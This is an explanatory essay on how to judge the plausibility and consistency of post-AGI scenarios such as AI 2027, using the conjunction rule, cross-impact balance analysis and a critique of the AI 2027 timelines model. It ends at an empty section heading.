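# Judging Whether Post-AGI Scenarios Are Plausible and Consistent

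## What is a post-AGI scenario, and why is a detailed one hard to judge?

A post-AGI scenario is a concrete description of how the world develops once artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists, or of a world that has had it for a long time. AGI is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do, at least as well as they do. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Forecasters, investors and novelists have all written post-AGI scenarios. Unlike a bare prediction ("AGI by 2030"), a scenario fills in the steps, such as who builds what and when, who loses a job, and how a government reacts.

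Definitions of "AGI" vary widely. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists eight, ranging from a system that does most economically valuable work at human level to one that changes society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. (The review comes from RAND, an American policy research organisation; language models drafted most of the text and the researchers checked it.) In a 2023 survey of AI researchers cited in the review, the median forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

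Part of that gap comes from the time between building a system and putting it to use. Sarma and colleagues therefore separate the moment a capability first exists from its deployment, and both from its effect on society. After American factories first adopted electricity, productivity gains took two to four decades to appear across whole sectors. So a scenario in which AGI arrives in 2030 and offices are still full in 2035 may be consistent if "arrives" means that the capability first exists.

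### What the author claims

The same feature can be a fault in one scenario and harmless in another, because authors write scenarios for different purposes. A forecast gives its author's best guess at what will happen, so wrong dates count against it. An exploratory set describes several futures that its authors consider plausible but do not predict, much as defence planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without first agreeing how likely one is. The typical fault of such a set is that it omits a future nobody thought of. A prescriptive scenario shows what its authors think should happen. A novelist makes no claim about the real future, though most readers still expect the invented world to be consistent.

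How much an unlikely assumption weakens a scenario depends on the scenario's purpose. Suppose a scenario depends on a treaty that neither the US nor the Chinese government shows any sign of wanting. That is a serious weakness in a forecast. It isn't one by itself in a prescriptive scenario, because the author is asking the two governments to sign, but the author should give a reason to think the treaty would work. An exploratory set can include the treaty in one of its futures, and a novel doesn't need to defend it.

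### Four test cases

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), published on 3 April 2025, presents its five authors' best guess about the arrival of superhuman AI. Their stated goal was predictive accuracy. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the text in a livelier style. The authors wrote the story one period at a time, then discarded the draft and started again, drawing on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than a hundred people. The story opens in mid-2025 with clumsy AI assistants. A fictional company called OpenBrain builds the world's largest data centres, stays three to nine months ahead of its rivals and automates its own AI research. The story then splits into a "race" ending and a more hopeful "slowdown" ending. The authors considered 2027 the single most likely year for AGI, though their median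 dates were somewhat later. Kokotajlo has since moved his estimate to about 2030.

Four of those authors, with Brendan Halstead and Ryan Greenblatt, later wrote the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040: Plan A* (2026). They had predicted that the race would end in extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and Plan A describes what they want instead. In the scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race, which delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. All AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and the great powers settle into what the authors call mutually assured compute destruction, a stand-off like nuclear deterrence, but with computing hardware as the target. The authors recommend this course but don't expect governments to take it. They do predict its effects, so the scenario is a recommendation up to the deal and a forecast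 afterwards. In its announcement post, the AI Futures Project called the plan plausible enough to aim for.

Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), published on 22 February, is written as a memo to investors from June 2028. James Van Geelen, who founded the firm, and the AI entrepreneur Alap Shah wrote it, according to Brady (2026) in *The viral ‘Ghost GDP’ essay predicting a devastating AI doom loop*. They called it a scenario and not a prediction, and wanted to model a risk that few people had explored. In their 2028, the best AI agents are much smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, yet American unemployment is 10.2% and the S&P 500 share index has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. Companies lay off office workers and spend the savings on AI. The workers then spend less, and the companies that used to sell to them protect their margins by buying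 more AI. "Ghost GDP" is the memo's term for output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates through the real economy.

The Scottish novelist Iain M. Banks published his Culture novels between 1987 and 2012. The Culture is a civilisation of seven or eight humanoid species whose space-dwelling members formed a loose federation about nine thousand years ago. The New Atlantis' *The Ambiguous Utopia of Iain M. Banks* explains that Minds, AIs of almost unlimited power, govern it, and that most of its citizens live on Orbitals, vast rings that circle stars. Banks told Strange Horizons that he began with a society that had to be able to prove, not just assert, that it was generally doing right when it interfered in other societies. His essay *A Few Notes on the Culture* (Banks, 1994), posted to the Usenet discussion network that August, opens with the disclaimer "It's only a story"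 and sets down the history and philosophy behind the books.

### Possible, plausible, probable, consistent

A future is possible if neither logic nor the known laws of nature rule it out. It is plausible if known or credible mechanisms could bring it about, a judgement that comes without a number. It is probable if someone has put a number on it and the number is high. A Chinese-American treaty on AI in 2029 is clearly possible and perhaps plausible, and the people who propose it do not think it probable. (Which of these an author should aim for is itself in dispute.)

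A scenario is internally consistent if no part of it contradicts another part or the scenario's own assumptions. A reader can check this without looking anything up. For example, Kokotajlo and colleagues put OpenBrain's rivals three to nine months behind. If they had later put a rival two years behind without an event to explain the change, the scenario would have been inconsistent, regardless of how far apart real companies were. Checking whether a scenario agrees with outside facts is a separate test that requires outside evidence. For example, Citrini Research's scenario puts the S&P 500 close to 8,000 in October 2026, which a reader can check against market records.

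A scenario can pass either test and fail the other. Ships in the Culture novels travel faster than light, which known physics forbids, but Banks could still keep their speeds consistent from one book to the next. In one respect a contradiction is the worse defect, because no future could match the scenario as written, while a wrong share price may leave most of the story intact.

### Why detail persuades

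Adding a detail to a story can never make the story more probable. Every case in which A and B both happen is also a case in which B happens, so the probability of both, P(A&B), is at most P(B). This is the conjunction rule, and it holds whether or not A and B influence each other.

People break the rule easily. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, Tversky and Kahneman (1983) gave 142 undergraduates a sketch of Linda, who is 31, single and outspoken, studied philosophy and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. Most of the students (85%) chose the second answer, although every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

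The students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist. To check, Tversky and Kahneman asked 119 others to rate the probability of each statement on a nine-point scale, which gives no reason to read the phrase that way. Even so, 82% rated the conjunction higher. The error rate fell to 56% when people were asked which statement they would bet on. Among 64 graduate students who had taken several statistics courses, 36% made the error on the rating scale. Psychologists have continued to debate how much of the Linda result comes from the ordinary conventions of conversation.

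The forecasting experiments in the same paper are less open to that objection, and they bear directly on scenarios. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that relations would be completely suspended in the same year. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the invasion with the suspension. The experts therefore rated the combination more than three times as probable as the suspension alone, although it cannot be more probable because it includes the suspension. Estimates from 245 students showed a smaller gap in the same direction,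 with 2.2% for a North American flood that drowns more than a thousand people and 3.1% for a Californian earthquake that causes such a flood.

*Conjunction Fallacy* notes that since each group saw only one statement, nobody can have taken the short version to mean "suspension but no invasion". The same design means that no individual forecaster contradicted himself. This isn't very reassuring, because readers of a scenario also see only one version, the long one, without the short one for comparison.

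A causal link between two facts seems to lead people to judge the pair more probable than one of the facts alone. Tversky and Kahneman asked 115 students about a Mr F., picked at random from a health survey, and 58% thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. When the question paired Mr F.'s heart attack with the age of an unrelated Mr G., the error fell to 29%, even though the probability of each separate fact was the same as before. Their explanation is that people naturally ask how likely an effect is once its cause is in place. The answer is often high, which raises their estimate for the cause and effect together. In another problem, students ranked a murder as more likely when the statement included a motive. They found that this effect is strongest when the motive is reasonable but would not have come to mind unprompted.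 Good scenario writers supply reasons like this throughout.

In 1982, Kahneman and Tversky described a related habit, the simulation heuristic, in which people judge how likely an outcome is by how easily they can imagine a story that leads to it. A vivid scenario gives them that story ready-made. The Citrini memo may be an example. Three days after it came out, Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn’t Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested that the week's market dip was the first to be partly caused by a self-published work of fiction. But investors who sold were not necessarily misled by a vivid story, since anyone who learns of a real risk for the first time has some reason to adjust.

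### Twenty steps at 90%

A long scenario contains dozens of steps. Take one with only twenty, each with a 90% chance of happening, and assume that they are independent, so that the outcome of one step gives no information about the others. The chance that all twenty happen is 0.9 multiplied by itself twenty times:

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12

That is about 12%, even though a reader would have found every step plausible. If each step were 95% likely, the whole story would be about 36% likely. Each step would have to be nearly 97% likely for the whole story to have an even chance.

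Defenders of detailed scenarios can answer that the steps are seldom independent. The correct calculation multiplies the probability of each step given that all the earlier ones have happened. If the first step has a 90% chance and each of the other nineteen has a 99% chance once the earlier ones have happened, the whole scenario has a probability of about 74%. Some steps in AI scenarios do make later ones more likely. For example, a company that has automated its research will probably produce its next model sooner. Still, the whole scenario can't be more probable than its least likely step, and correlation can also lower its probability. If rapid progress makes a government crackdown more likely, then each success lowers the odds of the next, and the true figure could be below 12%.

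In fairness, nobody expects the exact story to happen. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that they are "depicting one of many possible futures", and OpenBrain stands for whichever company leads the field. The scenario then represents a class of futures whose probabilities add up, so a hundred distinct variants at 0.2% each make 20%. But this defence works only if the author states beforehand which details may change and which may not. Otherwise people can later widen the class to include almost any outcome.

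The remaining defence of detail is that it helps people argue about a scenario. Sarma and colleagues report that, according to proponents, specific milestones force critics to say which step they find implausible. Sceptics reply that a series of individually plausible steps can still make an implausible whole. Kokotajlo and colleagues add that concrete predictions let people work out years later who was right. The AI Futures Project makes a stronger claim, that most AI policy proposals prove unworkable once someone tries to write down in detail how they would succeed. If so, detail may make the writer less confident even while it makes readers more confident.

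The proponents are right that a vague forecast is hard to criticize, but it isn't always fair to demand that a critic name the faulty step. A critic who gives each of twenty steps a 90% chance has no faulty step to name, and can still reasonably conclude that the whole scenario probably won't happen. Tversky and Kahneman thought scenarios were useful for stimulating the imagination and for showing that an outcome is feasible, but misleading as the main way to estimate probabilities. One of their reasons applies to any scenario in which a plan succeeds. The plan succeeds through a chain of likely steps, which makes a good story, but it could fail in many ways that are each too unlikely to seem worth including. People who judge by scenarios therefore tend to underestimate the chance of failure.

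## How can contradictions inside a scenario be found step by step?

It is hard to estimate how probable a long scenario is, but easier to check whether its parts fit together, because most of the evidence is in the scenario itself. The check is still difficult because there are so many parts. Readers tend to compare each event with the one before it, so they can easily miss that an assumption about ownership on page three rules out the tax system on page sixty. Scenario researchers, many of whom work on energy, climate and defence, have developed methods for comparing the parts step by step.

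### Striking out impossible pairs

The Swiss astronomer Fritz Zwicky developed morphological analysis in the 1940s, partly to survey every possible type of jet engine. The Swedish researcher Tom Ritchey later adapted it to social and political questions. The analyst lists the scenario's main variables, such as who owns the AI, and a few possible states for each. Picking one state for every variable gives a complete but crude description of a world.

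Ten variables with three states each give 3¹⁰ = 59,049 such worlds, too many to read through. Many of them fail for the same reason, so the analyst can take two states at a time and ask whether they could exist together. Ritchey calls this cross-consistency assessment. Ten variables form 45 pairs, and each pair of variables has 3 × 3 = 9 pairs of states, so there are 405 pairs of states to check. Each pair that could not exist together rules out the 3⁸ = 6,561 worlds that contain it, or one in nine. A published scenario has one state per variable at any given date, so testing it at that date means checking only 45 pairs.

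A pair can get a "no" for different reasons. Some pairs are contradictory by definition. In Plan A, for example, all AI research is public, so no company can have a secret training method. Other pairs conflict with what people know about the world, such as a hundredfold increase in computing with no increase in electricity supply. Rejecting these pairs goes beyond checking internal consistency, because it relies on outside facts. Ritchey also lets analysts strike out pairs they find unacceptable, which makes sense when they are choosing a policy but not when they are testing whether a scenario is consistent.

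Most pairs in a social scenario are less clear-cut. Elected governments and giant private companies coexist today, although each limits the other. A yes-or-no method can't record this partial conflict.

### Adding up the pressures

Cross-impact balance analysis replaces the yes or no with a score. Wolfgang Weimer-Jehle of the University of Stuttgart developed it in 2001 and described it in full in 2006. *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis* (Weimer-Jehle, 2009) recounts that earlier cross-impact methods, which go back to 1968, were criticized for basing complex calculations on expert opinion; his method requires little more than addition.

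For every state of every variable, experts judge how strongly it promotes or hinders each state of the other variables, usually on a scale from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly promotes). To test a world, the analyst takes the scores that belong to its chosen states and adds them up. The world is consistent if every chosen state has the highest total for its variable, or ties for the highest. In symbols, zᵢ is the chosen state of variable i, and Cᵢⱼ(k, l) is the effect of state k of variable i on state l of variable j. The rule is

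Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, zⱼ) ≥ Σᵢ Cᵢⱼ(zᵢ, l)

for every variable j and every state l of that variable.

This example uses a small post-AGI world with three variables. The AI belongs to a few companies, to the government, or to all citizens through a fund in which each has a share. People live either on government payments or on dividends from their own shares. Political power belongs either to voters or to a small group that nobody can vote out. The states of these variables combine into 3 × 2 × 2 = 12 possible worlds. The scores below are illustrative. Each row shows how one state affects the states in the columns, and a row's scores for any one variable add up to zero. Weimer-Jehle recommends this because whatever promotes one state should hinder its alternatives.

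| Effect of ↓ on → | Companies own | Government owns | Citizens own | State payments | Dividends | Voters rule | Small group rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Companies own | – | – | – | +2 | −2 | −2 | +2 |
| Government owns | – | – | – | +2 | −2 | −1 | +1 |
| Citizens own | – | – | – | −3 | +3 | +2 | −2 |
| State payments | +1 | 0 | −1 | – | – | −1 | +1 |
| Dividends | −1 | −1 | +2 | – | – | +1 | −1 |
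| Voters rule | −2 | +1 | +1 | 0 | 0 | – | – |
| Small group rules | +1 | +1 | −2 | +1 | −1 | – | – |

Each score needs a reason. Company owners can buy political influence, so company ownership has a score of −2 for voters. People who live on state payments depend on whoever can stop those payments, so voters lose another point. Voters are likely to tax or break up a few very rich companies, so the first column has a −2.

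Consider a familiar hopeful scenario in which a few companies own the AI, the state pays everyone an income and voters stay in charge. Voters get −2 from company ownership and −1 from state payments, a total of −3. The small group gets +2 and +1, a total of +3. Voters are supposed to rule in this scenario, so it fails. The next table gives all the totals for this scenario and for the same scenario with a small group in power.

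| Variable | If voters rule | If a small group rules |
|---|---|---|
| Owner (assumed: companies) | Companies −1, government +1, citizens 0: fails | Companies +2, government +1, citizens −3: passes |
| Income (assumed: state payments) | Payments +2, dividends −2: passes | Payments +3, dividends −3: passes |
| Power | Voters −3, small group +3: fails | Voters −3, small group +3: passes |

So the grim version is consistent, but the hopeful one isn't. The only other consistent world of the twelve is the one in which citizens own the AI, live on dividends and hold power as voters.

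Morphological analysis would not have ruled out the hopeful world, because the contradiction appears only in the totals. Private companies can coexist with elections and with state payments, and elections can coexist with state payments, as in any democracy with a public pension.

"Consistent" has a stricter meaning here than usual. The hopeful world contains no contradiction in the ordinary sense and might exist for years, but on these scores it is under pressure to change. To see what it would become, the analyst can switch every losing state to the alternative with the highest total and then repeat the calculation, a procedure called succession. In the first round, the government takes over the AI and the small group takes power. In the second, the AI passes back to the companies, and after that nothing changes. Succession is mainly a way to search for consistent worlds. Its steps are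 not a forecast, because they have no dates and Weimer-Jehle describes four different rules for taking them.

The totals also reveal indirect effects. In Weimer-Jehle's example, five acquaintances each agree, disagree or are indifferent on a public question. Only two of the 243 possible combinations are consistent, and in both Tom and Ray hold the same opinion, although neither directly influences the other. Someone who compared only Tom with Ray would not see that a disagreement between them is inconsistent.

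Real studies are larger, usually with 10 to 20 variables that have two to four states each, according to *Socio-technical energy scenarios* (Weimer-Jehle, Vögele and colleagues, 2020). That gives thousands to billions of combinations, few of which pass. Studies of this size also need many expert judgements. Ten variables with three states each require 810 scores, two for each of the 405 pairs of states from different variables, because experts must score the effect of A on B separately from the effect of B on A.

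### A test on climate scenarios

Researchers have also applied the method to scenarios that other people wrote, which is closer to what a critic of AI 2027 would have to do. In 2000 the IPCC, the United Nations panel that assesses climate science, published 40 scenarios of future greenhouse gas emissions, which six modelling teams had built on four storylines. The panel called all 40 equally valid and gave none a probability, a choice still in dispute.

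Schweizer and Kriegler (2012), in *Improving environmental change research with systematic techniques for qualitative scenarios*, scored the assumptions behind the IPCC's four storylines and found that the storylines varied widely in internal consistency. They also ranked a very large number of other combinations of assumptions and found that the IPCC's set underrepresented futures with highly carbon-intensive development.

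Schweizer gives more detail in *Link Foundation 2008-2010 Energy Fellowship Report*, which summarises an earlier version from her doctoral thesis. Some very carbon-intensive futures, with emissions that might exceed anything in the IPCC's set, were perfectly consistent and stayed that way when she changed the underlying judgements. The IPCC's lowest-emission scenarios were more sensitive, and became substantially more consistent when she assumed that global environmental policy had a stronger influence on energy systems. She noted that actual emissions had recently been tracking the highest rates the IPCC considered. This is weak support for the carbon-intensive futures, because a few years of data are a poor guide to a century and the growth of emissions later slowed.

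Schweizer interpreted the less consistent scenarios as unstable or transitional. The Canadian Cascade Institute's *Cross-Impact Balance Analysis (CIB)* similarly describes the method as a way to identify possible stable futures. This matters because most post-AGI scenarios describe a transition. A poor consistency score would hardly count against the Citrini memo, which is set in the middle of a crisis, but it would be a serious objection to the Culture, which is supposed to have lasted about nine thousand years.

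### Rules for a whole sequence of events

Both methods examine a world at one moment, whereas AI 2027 is a sequence of events. *Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, 2026) makes this criticism and describes a program that also checks the sequence. The analyst lists the facts that can change, the events that change them, and the conditions each event requires, then writes rules that must hold throughout. The program generates stories up to a set number of events, leaving out any that break a rule.

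Their running example is a simplified version of a planning exercise that the oil company Shell ran in 1972, the year before the Arab oil embargo. Shell's own scenarios focused on oil supply and producers' revenues, and the researchers added the war. The facts include whether Israel and Egypt are at war, whether the United States has resupplied Israel, whether the oil cartel OPEC is acting together, and whether OPEC is embargoing the United States. One rule is that OPEC must be acting together for there to be an embargo.

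In the disruption story, war breaks out, the United States resupplies Israel, and the cartel responds with an embargo. The program accepts this story, but rejects it if the cartel then splits, because it ends with a divided cartel enforcing an embargo. Checking each event separately would miss this contradiction, because the cartel was united when it imposed the embargo and still united just before it split. An author could repair the story by having the cartel lift the embargo before it splits.

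Abdelwahed and colleagues also express plausibility as rules. An action must further the actor's aims, respond to something done to the actor, or start a chain of events that leads to one or the other. Every action after the first must be connected to something earlier. An outside event, such as the outbreak of war, must lead someone to act, and no actor may act from a situation that the story has already passed through. The embargo satisfies these rules because the analyst listed it among the cartel's aims. If the analyst had left those aims blank, the program would have rejected the whole disruption story as implausible, even though its events would be the same.

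Several of these rules come from research on computer-generated stories, where they make a plot believable. But in real history, leaders sometimes act against their own interests, and some shocks get no response. Causal links also led many of Tversky and Kahneman's participants to overestimate how likely combinations of events were. A story that passes is well constructed, but it may not be plausible in Abdelwahed and colleagues' sense, which is that it can happen.

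The researchers tested the program on six countries, starting from relations on 1 January 2021 and allowing up to five events. Six countries form 15 pairs, so there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768 possible combinations of wars. The program returned eight stories, in which a total of five different pairs of countries were at war. All three wars that broke out among the six countries by January 2026 appear in the stories. That is a good result, but the researchers reported it after those wars had begun, so hindsight may have shaped the model's rules. In a second test, on shipping, the stories for the Suez Canal included the blockage of March 2021 and the diversion of container ships from the Red Sea from December 2023, but not the factory stoppages of January 2024.

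### Where the checks fail

Each score is a judgement, and changing one by a single point can reverse a result. In the worked example, a world in which the government owns the AI, the state pays people and a small group rules fails by one point, because company ownership totals +2 and government ownership +1. Yet one would expect roughly this world from an authoritarian state with AGI. If an expert raises the effect of a small ruling group on government ownership from +1 to +2, the totals tie and the world passes. Nobody can measure which of the two scores is right. Analysts can at best write down the reason for each score, so that others can dispute it, and vary the scores, as Schweizer did, to see which results stay the same.

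Checking assumptions in pairs can also miss a conflict among three. Suppose a government with no assets of its own pays everyone a generous income, collects almost no tax, and neither borrows nor prints money. Any two of these are possible together, but all three are not. The government can pay generously if it borrows, prints money or collects more tax, and it can avoid all of these if it pays very little. Cross-impact scores don't solve this, because a ban on borrowing hinders generous payments only when taxes are low, and a fixed score can't express that condition. The analyst can merge the variables into one or write a three-way rule, as Polyscene allows, but has to notice the conflict first.

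The opposite mistake is to rule out a pair because nobody can imagine it. In 1975 an analyst would probably have ruled out a China with both Communist Party rule and a large stock exchange in Shanghai, but the exchange reopened in 1990 with the Party still in power. The risk of this mistake is greater for post-AGI scenarios, because everyone's sense of which conditions can coexist comes from societies in which people did the work. Kemp-Benedict (2012) concluded in *Telling better stories* that cross-impact balances should be useful for the next round of climate scenarios, and more useful when combined with techniques that ensure the scenarios are diverse.

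Correctly judging a scenario inconsistent can still mislead someone preparing for disasters. *Using Cross-Impact Analysis for Probabilistic Risk Assessment* (2022) argues that versions of the method without probabilities are a problem in risk assessment, where estimates should err on the high side. An analyst who keeps only the consistent scenarios will discard an unstable combination that might last only a year but still do enormous damage.

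A world can also pass every check and still be unreachable from the present. The basic cross-impact balance method does not show how to get from the present to a given world, though some researchers have tried to add time to it. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) covers the years from 2025 to 2050 and allows for shocks that alter the scores. In the worked example, the world in which citizens own the AI is just as consistent as the one in which a small group rules, but succession led to the small group when it started from company ownership, state payments and voters in charge. Getting to citizen ownership would take something from outside the table, such as a law that gives everyone dividend-paying shares, passed while voters still have the power to do so. An author who depicts that world should explain who passes the law, and when.

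## Can a forecasting model justify the dates in a scenario?

Consistency checks can show that one event must come before another, but not how many months lie between them. In AI 2027, OpenBrain has an AI that outperforms its best programmers by March 2027, and superintelligence follows before the end of that year. AI 2027 supports the first date with a published forecasting model, about 300 lines of code that anyone could run.

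### How the model works

Lifland and Jurkovic (2025), in *Timelines Forecast*, try to predict when a leading AI company will have a "superhuman coder". This is an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times faster, and cheaply enough to run 30 copies for every human engineer. (Eli Lifland also co-wrote AI 2027.)

The forecast starts from a measurement by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR timed skilled people on a set of mostly software tasks and checked which of the tasks AI models could complete. A model's 80% time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In March 2025 the figure for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet was 15 minutes.

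Nikola Jurkovic's central estimate of the horizon a superhuman coder needs was 1.5 months of work. Lifland's was ten years, partly to allow for the limitations of METR's tasks, and his 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years. For the time it takes the horizon to double, they settled on 4.5 months. METR's data showed a doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, but every 3.5 months from 2024 on, though the latter figure is based on few models.

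They then estimated how likely that pace was to last. Each gave a 40% to 50% chance to steady doubling (exponential growth) and a 40% to 45% chance to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. They gave the remaining 10% to a slowdown. The table shows what each curve implies for their central estimates, before any other adjustment.

| | Jurkovic: 1.5 months of work | Lifland: 10 years of work |
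|---|---|---|
| Doublings needed from 15 minutes | 10 | 16.3 |
| Time needed if every doubling takes 4.5 months | 45 months | 73 months |
| Time needed if each doubling takes 10% less time | 29 months | 37 months |

The two forecasters' estimates of the requirement differ by a factor of 80. This difference puts their dates more than two years apart on the steady curve, but only about eight months apart on the accelerating curve.

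The reason is that the doublings crowd together. Suppose the first takes six months and each later one takes 10% less time. The total for infinitely many doublings is

6 + 6(0.9) + 6(0.9)² + … = 6 / (1 − 0.9) = 60 months.

The first ten doublings take 39 months, the next ten take about 14, and the infinitely many that remain fit into the last seven. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months instead, they all fit into 45 months, so a horizon of 15 minutes in March 2025 becomes infinite around the end of 2028. After that, the formula gives no meaningful answer.

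The model also assumes that AI will speed up AI research. Lifland estimated that a superhuman coder would make algorithms improve 8.5 times as fast, and Jurkovic 5.5 times. Algorithms and computing power each count for half of AI progress in the model, so Lifland's estimate makes overall progress (8.5 + 1)/2, or 4.75, times as fast. The multiplier starts close to 1 and grows as AI approaches the goal. It applies to every curve, so even the "exponential" one bends upwards over calendar time.

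The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) reports that, with all settings at Lifland's median values, the model gives January 2027 on the accelerating curve and September 2028 on the steady one. The model therefore produces the story's date only with the accelerating curve or with favorable values for the other settings.

Lifland put more trust in a second model. It starts from the date when AI matches the best humans on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take people up to eight hours, and adds the time needed to close each gap between doing well on that test and doing the real job. In months of progress at the 2024 pace, his central estimates were 18 for longer tasks, 3 for large codebases, 6 for working without ready-made feedback and 6.9 for becoming fast and cheap enough. He added 3.1 for two smaller gaps and 5.5 for unforeseen difficulties. The model's median was December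 2028. After allowing for factors outside both models, Lifland gave a median of 2030, Jurkovic gave 2028, and three professional forecasters from FutureSearch gave 2033.

Kokotajlo later said that the team had mostly finished writing AI 2027 before METR published its graph. The time-horizon model therefore can't be the source of the story's date, and served instead as a check on a date the team already had.

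### What titotal found

In June 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal published a long critique of the model, much of it about the accelerating curve. Lifland and Jurkovic had cited the recent faster doubling as evidence for the curve, but it could also be a one-time gain from training models to act as agents, or a move to a faster exponential. They had also argued that going from one-month to two-month tasks takes less new skill than going from one day to two. But titotal doubted that this holds for systems that learn from examples, because there are many more tutorials for short jobs than for year-long ones.

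Lifland and Jurkovic's third argument was that companies were releasing models sooner after training, about one month for Grok 3 against a rumoured seven for GPT-4. But if older models waited longer for release, then more time separated them from the new ones than their release dates suggest, and the true growth was slower, not faster. In any case, an argument that growth will be faster than exponential doesn't justify this particular curve or the 10% reduction, which the original model treated as certain.

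The next objection was that the starting point hardly matters. A Reddit user changed the initial horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the most likely arrival date was still in 2026. The change adds 36 doublings, but with Lifland's central estimates on the accelerating curve it delays the result by only about eight months, because the infinite series of doublings takes 45 months in total. Lifland and Jurkovic answer in an appendix, written by Lifland, that anyone who lowers the starting horizon that far should also lower the probability of acceleration, since the arguments for it are stronger for long tasks. The answer is reasonable, but by giving it they concede that on this curve the date depends mostly on the assumed 10% and very little on the measured 15 minutes.

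The text also didn't match the code. The write-up fits an S-shaped curve to past RE-Bench scores and reads off a date in 2026 for matching the best humans, but the code instead drew the date from each forecaster's own range, which for Lifland ran from September 2025 to January 2031. titotal first called this a falsehood, then withdrew the word after finding the ranges in one of the write-up's tables. The formula for research speed-ups had a different problem. When run backwards, it implied that AI progress was already 66% faster than in 2022, while Jurkovic's own estimate was that AI tools had sped up algorithmic progress by 3% to 30%.

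The AI 2027 website also showed a graph of an accelerating curve through METR's data. No version of the forecasting model had produced that curve. According to the graph's caption, each doubling got 15% easier, but the model used 10%. The graph plotted Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15, and it left out the two oldest AI models, whose inclusion would have made the fit look worse.

titotal fitted two different curves, each with three adjustable parameters, to METR's 11 data points. Both fit the past data almost equally well, but by 2030 one gives an infinite time horizon and the other a few months. Six curves that a forecaster could plausibly defend gave arrival dates ranging from within a year to about 2035, or no arrival at all.

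One way to choose between rival curves is to test them on data not used to fit them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* did this for four measures of AI capability and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. A single jump to a faster trend would also fit that finding. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the doubling time of METR's 50% horizon during 2025 at roughly 3.5 months. So the faster pace lasted more than briefly, but growth with a constant doubling time of 3.5 months is still exponential.

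### What the authors conceded

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo, and paid titotal $500 under the team's bounty for finding errors. He agreed that the graph did not represent the model, dropped the argument about release dates, and accepted that the write-up should have been clearer about the "exponential" case and the RE-Bench dates. He also thought it plausible that the second model would be better without RE-Bench.

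He did not change his position on the main question. His updated model, finished in May, had medians of 2029 and 2030 but still gave a 25% to 40% chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027. Without the accelerating curve, that chance fell but stayed above 10%. He defended using judgement where data are missing and called the model the "least bad" one available. He was also clearly right to reject a suggestion that the S-shaped curve might level off at a RE-Bench score of about 0.5, since reference solutions already scored 1.0.

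A reader in the same discussion complained that the technical details looked like free parameters tuned to match the authors' intuitions. Lifland said he had tried not to do this but probably had done so to some extent, and agreed that having so many free parameters was a reason for distrust. Another participant suggested treating the model as a sanity check, to show that the team's view of the future doesn't obviously contradict reasonable assumptions. The model can better support this more modest use, but a model with this many adjustable settings could pass the same check for many other dates.

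Lifland had not had time to examine titotal's section on research speed-ups, the part of the model that later changed most. The AI Futures Project released a new model in December 2025 that tracks computing power, human labour and "research taste", the skill of choosing and interpreting experiments. With median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031. About two of those five years came from smaller research speed-ups before full automation. The old model had left out diminishing returns to software research, which the team had not realised, and a bug had made its early speed-ups too large. Another year came from counting the computing power that experiments need, one from slower growth in computing power and staff, and one from revised estimates, including slower-than-expected progress in time horizons.

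The team says its views changed more because of these improvements to the model than because of new evidence about AI. A scenario's date can therefore move by years without anything unexpected happening in the world. The choice of curve still mattered too. With Kokotajlo's settings, assuming a purely exponential trend delayed the predicted automation of coding by five years, to 2034. Such a trend with the faster doubling seen more recently gave 2030.

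### The most likely year and the median

Some of the argument about AI 2027 came from confusing the most likely year for AGI with the median. The most likely year, or mode, is the single year with the highest probability. The median is the date by which there is a 50% chance that AGI has arrived. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 18% in 2027, 14% in 2028 and 10% in 2029, and spreads the remaining 48% thinly over later decades. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 is 28%, and the median falls in late 2029.

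In AI forecasts, the most likely date is often earlier than the median, because progress could stall for decades but the forecast milestone can't arrive before today. In Lifland's first time-horizon model, the most likely year was 2026 and the median was August 2027. After the May update, they were 2027 and February 2029.

Scott Alexander's *Introducing AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, explains that Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because it was still his most likely year and changing it would have been annoying. Alexander suggested reading the story as an 80th percentile fast scenario, so about four in five of the futures they considered would be slower. A reader who takes "best guess" to mean "we expect this by 2027" will think the team expected faster progress than it did.

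Newspapers made a related mistake when the December model came out. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) says that the Guardian, the Independent and others exaggerated the change in the forecasts by comparing the old most likely year with the new median, though it adds that the team had not reported its old medians very prominently. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028 in April 2025, and in January 2026 it was December 2030.

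### Grading the story against 2025

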